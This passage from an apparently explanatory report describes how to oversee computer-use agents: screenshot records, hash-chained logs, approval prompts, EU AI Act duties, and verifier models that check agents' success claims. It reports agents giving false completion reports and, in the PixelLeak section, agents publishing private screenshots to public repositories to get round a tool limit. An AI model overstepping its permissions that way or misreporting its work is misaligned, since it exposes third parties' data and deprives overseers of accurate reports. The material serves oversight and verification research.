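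Magentic-UI saves screenshots at regular intervals, according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. A timer is simple to build, but it can miss short events. If the timer fires every five seconds, a message that stays up for two seconds has only a 40% chance of appearing in a screenshot.

### What fits in the frame

The tool layer often shrinks a screenshot before the model receives it, so the record should keep both the full-size image and the smaller one. Reviewers need the full-size image to catch errors such as a misread digit in a price, because they may not be able to read the smaller one either. They also need the smaller image to see what the model received, or they may blame it for misreading text that was blurred.

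A frame also leaves out whatever was further down the page. When Magentic-UI had to list a website's tuna appetizers, most of the wrong results came from runs in which it didn't scroll to the recipes in the appetizer section, although the section's header was visible. A frame showing that header could mislead an overseer into thinking the agent had checked the section. To expose this kind of omission, the software can save the scroll position and page length with each frame. It can also save an image of the whole page, but it should label that image as one the model never received.

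### Times and links

Every frame and action needs a timestamp from the same clock. If a log stores only their order, overseers can miss that a screen was stale. For example, a frame showing a $500 ticket seems to support the agent's purchase, even though the purchase went through several seconds later at $700.

Overseers also need to be able to find the right screenshot in the record. In Magentic-UI, an icon beside each action opens the matching screenshot, but one participant who had missed a moment still said "it's hard for me to go back". Most overseers start from the final report, so linking its claims to screenshots would help more than linking individual steps. Without those links, an overseer can miss that a claim is unsupported when the record contains a hundred unrelated screenshots.

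If the agent chooses which frame supports a claim, the connection between them also rests on the agent's word, and the frame may show a page that only looks relevant. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to give a step number for each claim. The software then fetches the frames from before and after that step and flags any claim without a step number.

### Protecting and keeping the record

An agent that can edit files might overwrite its own record, perhaps by accident while freeing up disk space. The software should therefore write frames to storage that the agent's account can't change. It can also make later changes detectable by calculating a fingerprint for each step:

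$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, f_i, a_i, t_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the frame at step $i$, $a_i$ is the action and $t_i$ is the time. $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short code so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. Each fingerprint includes the previous one, so replacing the frame at step 12 changes every fingerprint from that step on. Someone who controls the whole record could recalculate them all, so a copy of the last fingerprint has to be kept elsewhere.

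Fingerprints don't show that a frame was genuine when it was recorded. If an attacker alters the screenshot on its way from the display, as in the attack that Liu and colleagues describe, the fingerprint will match the altered image. The overseer could compare the recorded frame with one that a separate program captures directly from the display.

How long to keep the record depends on how long errors take to surface. A missing lamp becomes obvious within days, but a wrong figure on a tax form may not be noticed for a year, and a record kept only briefly will be gone by then. Magic Mirror Security's *ChatGPT browser assistants FAQs* says that OpenAI keeps ChatGPT agent's screenshots and action logs until the user deletes the chat, then removes them within 90 days. A user who deletes old chats may therefore lose the only evidence of what the agent did.

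### A worked example

Suppose an agent fills in a change-of-address form on a bank's website and ends with the report "Form submitted".

If the record has only a frame from before the click, the overseer sees the completed fields and the "Submit" button. This is enough to catch a wrong house number. It is almost no help with the claim itself, because the software took the image before the click could have any effect. In terms of the earlier formula for odds, the frame is about as likely when the submission fails as when it succeeds, so it should leave the overseer's confidence where it was. (An empty required field would be an exception, since the bank would probably reject the form.)

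A frame from after the click is more useful, but how much more depends on what is in it:

| Frame after the click | What the overseer can conclude |
|---|---|
| "Enter a valid postcode" | The site rejected the form, so the report is false |
| The same form, unchanged | The click missed, or the software took the frame too soon |
| A loading symbol | The outcome is still open |
| An empty form | The site accepted the form and cleared it, or the page reloaded and lost the entries |

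Now suppose the software waits for the page to settle and saves a confirmation page with the words "We have received your change of address" and a reference number. This is good evidence, because a site normally issues a reference number only after it has accepted a form. The time of the frame rules out a confirmation left over from an earlier attempt. The overseer should still read the whole page, since the customer may have to confirm the change by email. The site's message can also be wrong, as in the forged success responses that Yin and colleagues tested, but the overseer can check the reference number with the bank.

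### What current products offer

ChatGPT agent and Magentic-UI offer many of the same controls, though ChatGPT agent is no longer OpenAI's newest. (The company has announced agents called Dots, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*.)

| | ChatGPT agent | Magentic-UI |
|---|---|---|
| Live view | A reconstruction of the windows and the activity in them | The actual browser, which the user can operate |
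| Stored screenshots | Kept until the user deletes the chat, with none from periods when the user has control | Taken at regular intervals, with links from actions |
| Takeover by the user | Yes | Yes, at any point |
| Required watching | On certain sites | Not a listed feature |
| Approval prompts | For high-impact actions | Before irreversible actions |

Anthropic's computer use tool is harder to place in such a table because it is a kit for developers. Whoever builds the agent decides on the live view, storage and approval prompts, so two agents that run on the same Claude model can leave very different records.

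OpenAI's "watch mode" requires someone to watch the agent. This makes sense on a site where one wrong click can do serious harm, but it can at best ensure that somebody is present.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt stops the agent until a person agrees to its next action. Its value depends heavily on whether the person sees the screen or only the agent's description of it. In the earlier example, a click meant for "Dismiss" deletes an account. A prompt that reads "Allow the agent to click Dismiss?" repeats the agent's mistake, and even a careful person will approve it. If the prompt also includes the current frame with the click point marked, they have a good chance of stopping the click.

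In Magentic-UI, the person approving an action can compare the text with the live browser, but only if they look at the browser, which the pizza customer didn't do. Copilot Studio's review requests include a screenshot, but it doesn't always show the content that triggered the request. For any other product, the quickest way to find out what an approval prompt includes is to trigger one on a harmless test page.

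Some agents act through connected apps, where there may be no screen to show. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that its workspace agents need human approval by default before they write data to an organisation's apps, but that an agent's author can change this. Overseers should therefore check each agent's settings. The approval prompt should show the exact recipient, amount or text from the request that the software is about to send, because a summary written by the model could leave out an important detail.

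Approval has limits even when the person sees everything. The page can change between the approval and the click, so before acting, the software should check again that the target matches what the person approved. The person has also approved only an attempt, so checking whether it worked still requires a screenshot taken afterwards.

### What a good record costs

The demand on overseers' attention is probably the hardest burden to reduce. If an agent requests approval 60 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to check properly, the overseer spends 20 minutes a day on requests and will be tempted to start approving them without looking. Limiting requests to actions that are hard to undo, as Magentic-UI does, keeps the number down. Live views also require attention. Eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do other work while the agent ran, largely because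 it was slow. Overseers who work that way will miss much of the live view, so they need stored frames.

Storage is cheap by comparison. If an agent takes 50 actions per run and saves three half-megabyte frames for each action, a company with 1,000 runs a day would have about 14 terabytes after six months. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much would cost roughly $275 a month.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because a screenshot captures everything in view, including other people's data unrelated to the task. Covering only the password field, instead of pausing capture, would protect the password and keep the rest of the page in the record. A company can also restrict who may open the screenshots, and it can delete routine ones early while keeping those of payments, submissions and deletions longer.

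### How agents exposed 13,000 internal screenshots

Screenshots that agents made for reviewers have already caused a large leak. In *PixelLeak*, published by the company Glow on 29 September 2026, Yoni Gottesman and Noam Kesten report finding more than 13,000 internal images publicly visible on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The images came from developers at 343 organisations, according to Corvin (2026) in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*.

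In each case that Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to prove that a visual change worked. GitHub let people attach images to a code review through its website, but the agents used its command-line tool, which accepted only text. Many agents got around this by putting the screenshots in a public repository (a project folder that anyone can open) and linking to them from the private review.

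Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5. The developer asked the agent to change the colour of a header in a private Minesweeper project and wanted to see the result. The agent reasoned that images in a private repository would appear broken to reviewers and that it should add nothing else to the project, so it created a new public repository for the two screenshots. In its reasoning, it did not consider who else would be able to see them.

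In one real case, an agent at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees published a utility company's billing records. Images from a financial firm included a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a software vendor, over a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features months from release. In about a third of the affected organisations, the agents did not invent the method. Developers there were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews.

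Security teams had little chance of noticing. In 93% of cases, some of the images were in an employee's personal repository, outside the company's GitHub account. Automatic scanners also tend to miss secrets in screenshots because they only read text. Glow recommends checking the personal accounts of everyone who contributes to a company's private code, including people who have left. Glow is a vendor with an interest in publicising such problems, and it doesn't name the affected companies, but the mechanism is plausible and anyone can test it.

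GitHub (2026) had already added a way to attach images from the command line on 1 September, which removed the original obstacle. Agents with the updated tool therefore have a safer route. The update doesn't take down images that are already public, and an agent that has the old workaround saved as a skill may keep using it.

The developers were right to ask for visual evidence, but they shouldn't have let the agent decide where to keep it. If the tool layer saves the frames to a private location that reviewers can open, the agent has no reason to choose one itself. The agent's account also shouldn't have permission to create public repositories.

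### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to keep raw observations. Its logging and human oversight duties for "high-risk" systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were running late. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

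A personal shopping agent would normally fall outside these rules, but an agent for sifting CVs or managing staff performance has a high-risk purpose, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). This doesn't change if a person makes the final decision, because the European Commission disregards human involvement when it classifies a system.

Three articles matter most to an overseer:

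- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.
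- **Article 26** covers the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

A screenshot would count as "input data" under the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the Act's definition as "data provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" that the system uses to produce an output. But Article 12 explicitly requires logs to contain input data only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, and only when the search finds a match. For other systems, a log of clicks and times might be enough. The duty to keep logs for six months covers only what the system has recorded, so it doesn't require the system to record screenshots either. If the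 agent runs on a vendor's servers, the user may not control the logs at all.

One could reasonably argue for a stricter reading, because a log that contains only clicks and the agent's own account can't show that the agent misread the page, and so may not be adequate for identifying risks. It is unclear whether regulators will accept this argument. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 dealt only with which systems are high-risk and left the duties for later.

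Screenshots alone may not be enough either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls fall short of Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. For an agent with approval prompts, one practical response is to save each prompt exactly as the person saw it, along with their answer and how long they took. An investigator could then tell whether the person approved a clearly visible mistake or never had the chance to see it.

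## Checking a report against screenshots

An agent that takes 50 actions and saves three screenshots for each leaves 150 images per run, more than anyone will look through. Developers often leave the checking to a verifier, a program or model that judges whether a run achieved its task. Here the verifier is a second vision-language model that receives the task and the stored screenshots. Its false positive rate is the share of failed runs it passes, and its false negative rate is the share of successful runs it rejects. The false positive rate matters more for catching misreports, and these models have done worse on it.

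### Agreement bias

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 model configurations as verifiers on about 1,300 runs by web and desktop agents. The verifier saw each run as a sequence of screenshots and actions and labelled it a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as a pass. The study compared these labels with the benchmarks' own checks of the final state, after correcting clear errors in the checks for the web tasks.

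The models recognised between 80% and 96% of the successes but only between 34% and 78% of the failures. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve an agent's behaviour "agreement bias". GPT-5 caught the most failures.

Agreement bias does the most damage when the agent often fails. On the desktop tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 97% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The agent succeeded in only 22% of its runs, so these rates imply that more than half of the approvals were wrong.

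These verifiers didn't receive the agent's own text, so their errors can't be explained entirely by the confident wording that can mislead judges who read an agent's closing message. Some approved a run in which the agent was supposed to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind but put the first search result in the cart without sorting by price. In another run, a verifier approved an answer that nothing on any screen supported and wrote a justification for doing so.

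Taking a majority vote over eight answers per run from the same model barely helped. The share of failures caught went from 47% to 48% on the web tasks and from 63% to 62% on the desktop tasks. Voting removes random errors, but on failed web runs a single answer was right only 48% of the time, so the most common answer was often wrong. Choosing a verifier from a different model family than the agent didn't remove the bias either. The bias was worse when the verifier was weaker and when the agent was stronger, so a verifier that works today may become too lenient after the agent is upgraded.

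Andrade and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good run would involve. It then sees the whole run and its own description, and gives a verdict. If the task is to find the cheapest product, the description might mention sorting by price, which makes it easier to notice that the agent never did so. Results were worse when the model did both steps at once, because it fitted its expectations to the run.

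With the two steps, the models caught between 51% and 87% of failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 55% to 76% and GPT-5's from 78% to 87%. Most models also rejected more of the successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, passed 88% of them, down from 94%. Some of these rejections are defensible, because the benchmark's check accepts an agent that finds the cheapest item by luck, and many overseers would want to know that the agent had never compared prices.

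### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, present a more elaborate system from Microsoft Research, called the Universal Verifier. They compare it with two earlier judges of web agents:

- The WebVoyager judge receives the screenshots (the last 30 if there are too many) and the agent's final answer, but not its actions.
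- WebJudge extracts key points from the task, picks the most relevant screenshots, and judges those together with the actions.

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because it may contain false claims. This keeps a misleading answer from affecting the verdict, but WebJudge then can't check whether the answer is true.

The Universal Verifier uses all three kinds of evidence in a fixed order:

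1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, without seeing the run, and gives each criterion a number of points.
2. It scores the run on those criteria using only the text record of the agent's actions.
3. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
4. For each criterion, the software keeps the most relevant screenshots, up to five in a typical configuration. Later ones win ties because they are more likely to be up to date.
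5. A model notes what each selected screenshot shows about the criterion, and whether the criterion's assumptions hold. A product may be out of stock, for instance.
6. It scores the criteria again with this visual evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot takes precedence.
7. It looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
8. It gives a verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

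Writing the criteria before seeing the run serves the same purpose as the first step of the remedy for agreement bias. In early versions, a single model call both wrote and scored the criteria, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Early versions also added requirements that weren't in the task. For a task about finding a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify, one version required ticket prices and web links, and failed an agent that had done the job. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their improvement to better criteria.

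Scoring the run twice, once from the text alone and once with the screenshots, helps expose invented claims. A model given the screenshots may use them to fill gaps in the agent's account, which can make a claim look better supported than it was. If the two scores differ, the claim deserves a closer look.

Searching for side effects needs its own step because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. In one task, the agent only had to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, but it also put the sensor in a cart.

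The system reports a process score as well as the verdict:

process score = points earned / points available

An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall can get full marks for process, but the verdict is still failure because the user doesn't have the product. Developers can use the process score to decide what to fix, but an overseer checking a claim of success needs the verdict.

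Checking a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took about 65 model calls, 47 of them for relevance scores. Many of these calls can run at the same time, and a smaller model can do the relevance scoring.

### Catching a misread name

In one example, the user asked the agent to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The agent's action record gave the name as "Caron", which is plausible enough that a reader who had only the text would have little reason to question it.

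The first criterion was to identify the recommended face wash. In a published set of relevance scores for this task, two of the 14 screenshots scored 9 and 10 for that criterion, while the last four scored 0 because they concerned the purchase. The verifier could therefore examine just a few images closely. These showed the name "Cardon", and the agent lost a point for misspelling it.

In another case, the agent had to report on an image-captioning model. It wrote in its final answer that the model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the figure in the research paper's summary, which the agent had opened, was 2.8%. A person would probably miss this error because the agent had visited the right page and gave a believable number.

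The procedure would probably also catch the earlier lamp run in which the agent clicked the wish-list icon, because the most relevant screenshot contradicts the text record. But it would pass the run in which the tool layer took its last screenshot before the cart icon dropped back to 0, because that screenshot accurately shows what was on the display, and the display was misleading.

### Tests against human judgement

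Rosset and colleagues built a test set called CUAVerifierBench from runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with two people labelling each run. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the 140 runs and the second for the 106.

| Verifier and model | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected | Agreement with people (kappa) |
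|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% | 0.31, 0.13 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% | 0.43, 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% | 0.44, 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% | 0.33, 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% | 0.64, 0.58 |

(Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

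The Universal Verifier passed far fewer failures than the older judges with their original models, but it rejected about a third of the true successes. Switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 made them much stricter, so they passed fewer failures but also rejected more successes. As a result, their overall agreement with people improved only modestly, and for WebJudge on the 140 runs it got worse.

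Both the design and the newer model seem to contribute to the Universal Verifier's advantage, although Rosset and colleagues credit only the design. When they ran the verifier on GPT-4o, it still agreed with people better than the WebVoyager judge did with the same model (0.53 against 0.31), but it passed 36% of the failures among the 140 runs. Someone who copies the design but uses a weaker model shouldn't expect a false positive rate near zero.

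A stronger model doesn't reliably make up for a weaker design either. *VeriCUA* reports that, on a set of difficult runs, switching to a more capable model changed the accuracy of two other screenshot judges by −0.7 and +0.4 percentage points.

The 1% figure is probably optimistic. The researchers refined the verifier by testing it repeatedly on the same 140 runs. The published rates also imply that only about 59 of those runs were failures, and a verifier that judged all 59 correctly could still misjudge about 5% of failures in general. Fara-7B is also a weak agent by current standards, and agreement bias tends to be worse with stronger agents.

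### When people change their minds

The annotators judged each of the 106 runs twice, first without seeing the verifier's verdict and then after reading its reasoning. They changed 34 of their outcome judgements (16.6%), and 31 of those changes were from success to failure.

The rates in the earlier table use the labels that people gave after reading the verifier's reasoning. The choice of labels makes a large difference, as the counts implied by the published rates show:

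| | Before people saw the verdict | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that people called successes | 29 | 17 |
| Of these, rejected by the verifier | 18 | 6 |
| Runs that people called failures | 77 | 89 |
| Of these, passed by the verifier | 4 | 4 |

The verifier rejected 62% of what annotators independently judged to be successes. Its agreement with them was 0.39, while their agreement with each other was 0.57. The claim that the verifier agrees with annotators about as well as they agree with each other therefore holds only after they have read its explanation.

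The verifier passed 15 of the 106 runs, and people judged four of those 15 to be failures under either set of labels. The agent succeeded so rarely that even a false positive rate of 4% or 5% meant about a quarter of the approvals were disputed.

The judgements may have changed because the verifier found real errors that people had missed, or because people deferred to a detailed explanation. One annotator's comments support the first explanation for at least some runs. In one, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It applied the right filters, so the annotator trusted the result until the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the same list. In another run, the agent listed normal-sounding services at a UPS location, but they appeared in none of the screenshots.

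These errors are easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. But the study didn't test whether annotators would reject a well-written but wrong explanation. In the Magentic-UI experiment, a clearer display made reviewers more confident in false answers, so some deference to wrong explanations seems likely here too. An overseer can use the verifier's explanation with less risk of deferring to it by recording their own judgement first and then opening the screenshots it cites.

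### What the strictness costs

In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 100 of the agent's 900 success reports are false. At the rates measured on the 106 runs, the Universal Verifier would approve 552 of the true reports and 8 of the false ones. About 1.4% of the approved reports would be false, compared with 11% of the original reports.

The Universal Verifier would also reject 340 reports, including 248 that describe work the agent had really done. A person who reviewed every rejection would find nothing wrong in nearly three quarters of them. The WebVoyager judge with its original model would reject only 136 reports, but about 8% of those it approved would be false. The Universal Verifier is the better choice when a false report would cause serious problems, but it may not be worth the extra reviewing for routine errands.

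Its strictness also affects published scores. On the WebVoyager benchmark, GPT-5's success rate was 90.6% under the original judge and 71.0% under the Universal Verifier. The true rate is probably in between, since the original judge passes too many failures and the Universal Verifier rejects too many successes.

### What screenshots can't settle

Some facts never appear on the screen. *VeriCUA* points out that a run can look successful when the agent's edits are still unsaved. A screenshot of the edited document shows the text at that moment, but it may not show whether the file on disk contains it.

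Other facts are visible but easy to miss. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared people's verdicts on 120 completed desktop tasks with those of a model that examined selected screenshots and could request more. The model matched the human verdict on 95 tasks, and a program that read the application's state directly matched it on 113. The model had trouble when an agent typed two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells or formatted the wrong selection, and when the evidence was in a partly visible panel or had scrolled out of a terminal window.

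A window can also hide the evidence in a screenshot. Li and colleagues checked the screenshot judge for their WindowsWorld benchmark on 100 tasks and found that it agreed well with people overall. Its mistakes mostly occurred when the result was out of view. It wrongly passed runs in which an action seemed to have worked but another window hid the real result, and it wrongly failed runs in which the agent reached the right state and then minimised the window.

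Sometimes the record doesn't contain the image needed to settle whether a report is accurate. Dong and colleagues audited only runs with stored screenshots, but still couldn't reach a verdict on 5 of the 150. When *VeriCUA* worked from recordings of web tasks, its search for evidence left 23% of the runs unresolved, and for those it fell back on a quick initial judgment.

A missing screenshot can also mean that the agent never looked. The Universal Verifier counts this as an error even if no screenshot contradicts the answer. For example, an agent makes this error if it has to name the highest-ranked hockey team in the Western Conference but opens the standings for only one of the conference's two divisions.

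When the agent did the work but the recorder didn't capture it, the Universal Verifier must still return either success or failure, which may explain some of its wrong rejections. As in a review by hand, "can't tell" would be a more useful verdict, along with a note of which fact is missing. Someone could then look up that fact in the files, the database or the live account.

### When the agent and the verifier make the same mistake

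A second model helps only if it notices errors that the first one made. Suppose an agent and its verifier each misread 5% of the labels on screen. If their errors are unrelated, the verifier will miss 5% of the agent's misreadings, and 2.5 misread labels in every 1,000 will get past both. If the verifier is equally accurate overall but repeats half of the agent's misreadings, 25 in every 1,000 will get past both.

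There is good evidence that models share errors, though most of it comes from text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

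Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so buying a better verifier from another vendor may add less independence than it seems to. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company.

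Adding more judges runs into the same problem. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, a standard estimate of the number of independent judges they are worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which means they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one.

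A majority vote can do worse than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others outvoted it too often.

Two models may share errors on screenshots more or less often than on exam questions. Both might misread the same faint label, or assume that a familiar green banner means success. Using different model families did not cure agreement bias, which suggests that shared errors extend to screenshots to some extent, but it doesn't show how often two models misread the same detail.

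An agent is the least independent checker of its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through typed commands. When their checks flagged an error, it was real about 93% of the time, but many wrong solutions passed without being flagged. Errors that an agent reports in its own work are therefore worth following up, but a passed check is much weaker evidence that the work is correct.

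Giving a verifier different evidence may help more than using a different model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A verifier could have checked the record for that evidence. For agents that use a screen, a developer can give the verifier the full-size screenshot when the agent saw a shrunken one, or a later frame that the agent never received.

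An overseer can measure the overlap directly by collecting runs in which the state proves the agent's report false, giving them to the verifier and counting how many it passes. Sorting the runs by the cause of the error helps, because a verifier that passes 5% of false reports overall might pass 40% of those in which the agent misread small text. Of two verifiers, the one that passes fewer of the agent's false reports is the better choice for that agent, even if the other scores higher on a public benchmark.

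## Checking a report against files, databases and the live machine

A verifier that sees only screenshots can't catch an error in the display itself. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows how much damage such an error can do. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants.)

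The indicator showed only that the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a position indicator as a root cause of the accident and calls the command signal an inadequate proxy. The operators also had no gauge for the water level over the core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank. Because that tank looked nearly full, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core partly melted.

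The NRC later required plants to show the position of these valves in the control room. A tool layer's "OK" after a click is like the old indicator. Reading the file, database record or setting that the agent was supposed to change is like checking a position sensor.

### How VeriCUA checks a run

*VeriCUA* describes a verifier that can do this, built by researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong. It starts after the agent has stopped. On a live machine, it works like this:

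1. A model inspects the machine to find out which apps it has, where they keep their data and how their databases are organised.
2. Using the instruction and what it found, the model writes a list of requirements and marks each as hard (needed for success) or soft.
3. For each hard requirement, the model tries to plan two checks that look in different places. A check can read the screen, a file, a database or a system setting.
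4. The software that runs the checks labels each result as attested or asserted. It also records whether the source is persistent, like a file, or volatile, like the current screen.
5. Fixed rules turn the results into a verdict of success, fail or abstain.

Inspecting the machine first keeps the model from inventing requirements, such as a file in a folder that the app doesn't use. Ordinary software applies the labels, because the model could treat the agent's claim as evidence if it applied them itself. The software also rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran.

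The verifier marks a hard requirement as met if one persistent, attested source confirms it, unmet if two separate checks contradict it, and unknown otherwise. It reports success if every hard requirement is met and failure if any is unmet. If some are unknown and none is unmet, it abstains. Requiring two contradictions is sensible because a search may find nothing only because it was run in the wrong place.

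Some requirements concern what changed during the run, so the verifier needs to know the state beforehand. In one test, a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other verifiers passed the run, but VeriCUA caught the error by checking the phone's media store. Finding three clips there would prove little by itself, since some could have been there already. VeriCUA therefore records the state of the app's storage before the agent starts.

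### A note that may not be saved

Suppose someone asks an agent to save a note that reads "Dentist, Tuesday 3 pm", and the agent reports that it has done so. The verifier has several sources, and they are evidence about different things:

| Source | Label | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The message "I've saved the note" | Asserted | What the agent claims |
| A log entry for a tap on "Save" | Asserted | What the agent tried to do |
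| The text on the current screen | Attested, volatile | What the app is displaying |
| The text in the app's storage | Attested, persistent | What the app has kept |

If the text is on the screen but not in the expected file, the note may be unsaved, or the app may keep its notes in a database. The verifier should check there before it decides, because the user only asked for the note to be saved, and a note saved outside the folder found in the first step still meets that request.

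If the stored note says "Thursday", a report that it says "Tuesday" is wrong, even if the screen shows "Tuesday". If the stored text is right, the verifier can pass the run without using the agent's message.

Stored data isn't always the best source, though. To check a requirement about appearance, the verifier has to look at the picture. In a recorded run from *VeriCUA*, the agent had to centre some text in a video. Every other judge passed the finished export, but a preview frame showed the text at the top.

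### How well it worked

The researchers tested VeriCUA on live machines in three environments: AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and ScienceBoard (scientific software). They compared it with two simpler verifiers. One was a vision-language model that was given only the instruction and the last screenshot. The other was a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once, with full access to the machine.

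| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs passed by the screenshot judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Failed runs passed by the script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| Failed runs passed by VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Successful runs passed by the screenshot judge | 69.7% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Successful runs passed by the script | 84.8% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| Successful runs passed by VeriCUA | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
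| Runs that VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |

VeriCUA had the lowest false positive rate in all three environments. The AndroidWorld figure is based on only three wrongly passed runs, so the true rate could be quite different. The OSWorld figure may be too high. VeriCUA passed 28 runs that the benchmark's own checker marked as failures, but the researchers concluded that the checker was mistaken in about 18 of them.

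A single final screenshot is also a weak baseline. The tests on live machines didn't include a verifier that selects evidence from the whole run, as the Universal Verifier does, so they don't establish that VeriCUA would perform better than one.

A better way to test access to state is to compare the same verifier with and without it. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could use only the screen and 82% when it could also run code to read stored data. The share of successful runs it passed rose from 58% to 88%, while the number of failed runs it passed stayed at three. So access to state let the verifier confirm good work that it couldn't confirm from the screen, but didn't make it stricter.

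VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports, which is the most relevant result for an overseer. At that rate, in the earlier example where 100 of 900 success reports are false, 20 false ones would get through. If VeriCUA also approved 71% of the 800 true reports, as it did on OSWorld, about 3.4% of the approved reports would be false, compared with 11% before checking.

The agent and all the verifiers in these tests ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so a better model can't explain VeriCUA's advantage. The advantage probably comes from the extra evidence and the rules for using it. But the verifier can still miss a mistake it shares with the agent. If both take "next Friday" to mean the same wrong date, the verifier will find that date in the calendar and pass the run.

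### What abstaining costs

When VeriCUA reached a verdict, it was right 95% of the time on AndroidWorld, 89% on OSWorld and 92% on ScienceBoard. It left between 18% and 30% of runs undecided, and those runs count as failures in the false positive rates. A verifier that always abstained would have a false positive rate of zero, so that rate means little without the share of runs decided.

Treating every abstention as a failure would also undercount the agent's successes. The published rates imply that VeriCUA abstained on about 79 of the 361 OSWorld runs, and that the agent had succeeded in roughly 42 of those, more than half. Counting them as failures is acceptable if the aim is to collect a clean set of successful runs for training, which is one of the uses the researchers intended. An overseer with customers waiting has to review the abstentions or accept some uncertainty.

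Checking state also takes more time and more tokens (the pieces of text that models process). In one set of AndroidWorld runs, VeriCUA took 97 seconds and used about 39,000 tokens per run, while the generated script took 60 seconds and used about 16,000.

### Business records that look right

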